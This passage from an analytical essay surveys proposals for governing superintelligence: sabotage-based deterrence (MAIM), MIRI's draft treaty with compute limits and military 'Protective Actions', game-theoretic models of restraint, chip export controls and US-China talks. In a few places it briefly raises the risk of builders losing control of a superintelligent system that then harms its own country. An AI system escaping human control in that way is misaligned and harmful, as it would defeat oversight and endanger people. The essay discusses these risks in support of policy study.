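Abecassis expects that a government will have to threaten wider punishment if it cannot guarantee that a rival's project will fail, and he thinks such threats are more likely to lead to war. Rehman and colleagues add that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Existing law does not clearly support this argument, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack and a training run is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do.

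MAIM's defenders also argue that critics blame it for dangers that any AI race would create. Governments would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider attacking whether or not anyone had written down an escalation ladder. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it does not show that a declared policy of sabotage would make leaders more cautious.

Hiding sabotage undermines its use as a warning under MAIM. Hidden sabotage is attractive because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary failure, and Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on anyone identifying the attacker. But they also expect early attacks to warn governments that they have crossed a line, which won't happen if a government thinks its software has a bug.

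They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Bombing Iran delayed enrichment, but it also led to inspectors losing access to the bombed plants. Iran could not strike back at the United States as China could. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the halt is the policy they favour.

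### A treaty with force behind it

In 2023 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* that governments should ban frontier AI development and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, puts that idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries and be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it.

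The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. Training some models in use in 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, had already used about four times this limit. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

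A limit on chips alone would stop working as training methods improve. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The treaty's upper limit is a hundred times its lower one, so at that rate, in a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could produce what takes 10²⁴ operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, a restriction that Scher and colleagues call regrettable but necessary. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them through interviews and embedded auditors.

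Under the draft treaty, a member that suspected another could request a challenge inspection like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both sides, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, a protection similar to the one Gromyko wanted in 1946. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by letting both powers run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the treaty's technical staff learn.

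The enforcement clauses are unusually explicit about coercion. Council members may call for sanctions or require a violator to give up chips. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

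The penalties Baruch proposed in 1946 would have applied only to countries that had joined. Article XII of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also covers countries that have not, although a treaty cannot normally take away the rights of a state that never signed it. They base the power to attack on self-defence, which would have to extend to attacks on a project that might be years from completion. A council would judge the attack afterwards, but the attacker may have a seat and a veto on it. The agreement also includes a promise not to retaliate, which the United States and China would each find the hardest clause to keep if the other bombed its data centres.

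The draft treaty addresses the case of a state that complies and later changes its mind. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. North Korea still had its reactor and plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a country that obeyed this treaty's exit clause would end up further from building the forbidden technology than when it gave notice. However, a country leaving in order to race would have a strong incentive to break that clause.

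Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. After each attack, the target country shut inspectors out of the places they most wanted to see, which is a serious drawback for a treaty that depends on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

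### If leaders understood the danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think an agreement would need much less force. They start from the usual premises for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if both premises are true, a race is almost suicidal, because rivals might attack the project, its builders might lose control of the system, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own democracy.

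They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let θ be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. It should hold back too if

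10θ > 2θ + (1 − θ)

which is true whenever θ is more than one-ninth. Inspection could then be far from perfect, since it would only have to persuade each government that there was a modest chance of the other's honesty. The answer depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think a race would be. The two lower rows use invented values.

| Leaders' view | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed in the rival |
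|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race is disastrous (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 per cent |
| A race is fairly safe | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 75 per cent |
| Winning is better than mutual restraint | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman assume rational, well-informed leaders because they want to refute the argument for racing on its own terms. Real leaders may disagree about the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it races to build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't race. A government that cared only about its own survival would race on those figures.

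Katzke and Futerman's argument about inspection is stronger. A ban on all military AI would fail because armies and businesses use much the same systems and inspectors would see too much. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and no economy would yet depend on it. If countries kept those sites separate from the computers that serve their armed forces, inspectors would learn few military secrets. In the terms used for 1946, A would be low and S high. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many small sites or use far fewer chips.

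### Superiority with an offer to share

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a different mix of threat and reward in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries decided they would do better to stop competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

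In the inequality that describes when a state yields, shared medicines and economic growth would lower Y, what the state loses by complying. Military superiority would make the coalition's threats more credible, but it would also raise r, the chance that a country that gave up the race would later suffer for it. Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security, and perhaps to attack before the coalition succeeds. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

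Amodei's emphasis had changed by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was starting to happen across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators. A rival government would concede less under pacing than under the 2024 plan, because it could slow its own companies without accepting permanent inferiority. But evaluators in American companies would reassure the Chinese government only if it had reason to trust their reports.

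### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it were likely to get powerful AI first. To protect Americans from a preventive attack, they want it to show restraint, by which they mean convincing other countries that it would not use its advantage to destroy their independence.

They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe, both extreme versions of the commitment problem. Sacrifices that look large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could make them, wait, and break its word. A government's intentions can also change, because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious as their power grows.

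They place more hope in a rival's uncertainty. Let g be the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible and the United States will get it, and n the chance that the United States would then abuse it. If abuse would cost the rival L and a preventive war would cost it K, the war looks worthwhile only if

gnL > K

Suppose L is 100 and K is 20. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage (g = 1), the United States has to bring n below 0.2 to prevent an attack. If the rival thinks the chance is only one in four (g = 0.25), n only has to stay below 0.8. Modest reassurance may therefore be enough while the technology remains uncertain, but it becomes less effective as the American lead becomes clearer.

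Patell and Guest's options include public commitments, rules inside government about who may use the most powerful systems, and instructions in the AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They are more interested in what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate other countries even if it wanted to. The strongest of these depend on technology that does not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would not trust American assurances about superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether the United States could deliberately earn that trust.

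### Chip controls as leverage

The United States already puts pressure on China's AI industry. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It did not say what China could do to have the restrictions lifted. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The controls were closer to brute force than to coercion, since they aimed to withhold chips whatever China did.

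The Trump administration bargained with its export controls on AI chips. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip in trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The United States gained minerals and money from these bargains, but none of them limited the AI that either country could build.

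The United States could offer China a dependable supply of chips in exchange for inspection. China might accept monitors in its largest data centres on those terms, much as countries accepted safeguards in the 1950s to get reactors. But the United States would have to be willing to give up its export controls, and Cold War governments often grew too attached to their sources of leverage to trade them away. The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips.

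The H20 episode also exposed a problem with technical monitoring. A device that reassures the seller's government can look to the buyer like a threat to its own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report their location and disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country. When American legislators proposed tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking or control. Nvidia denied that it did.

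### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The wording contains no limits on development, no inspections and no reference to chips.

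On 10 November, before travelling to China for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

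The incident channel resembles the direct link that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in June 1963. It could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable if either government adopted anything like MAIM. Each side can take part without revealing where its data centres are vulnerable, so the channel avoids the transparency-security trade-off. There is no public sign that either government obtained it by threatening the other. The channel also doesn't let either government check what the other is building, which every proposal for a halt requires.

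### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their closest parallel is the control of a scarce ingredient. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make, come from a few suppliers and take up physical space, so governments can count them. Today's politics also seem similar to those of 1946, when one country was ahead, its rival feared permanent inferiority, and each was reluctant to reveal its plants first.

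The analogy with uranium is weak partly because AI would be harder to inspect. The computation needed for a given level of AI ability may fall by two-thirds every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a first bomb does not shrink this way. Inspectors can seal a container of uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. AI also differs in who owns it. Governments owned the bomb programmes of the 1940s, while private companies do most of the leading work on AI and sell the same systems to hospitals, banks and armies. An authority that took over AI, as the consultants of 1946 wanted to take over uranium, would be running a large part of the modern economy.

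A lead may also be harder to keep than the comparison suggests. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects spying to keep rival AI teams close behind the leader too. If he is right, a country that hopes to use a monopoly to dictate terms may have very little time to do so.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to agree about. By the time Baruch spoke, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and experts disagree about whether it would be controllable or decisive. An uncontrolled AI might harm the country that built it as badly as its rivals. This danger gives governments a stronger common interest in restraint than they had in 1946, but only if their leaders believe it is real. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major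 powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.
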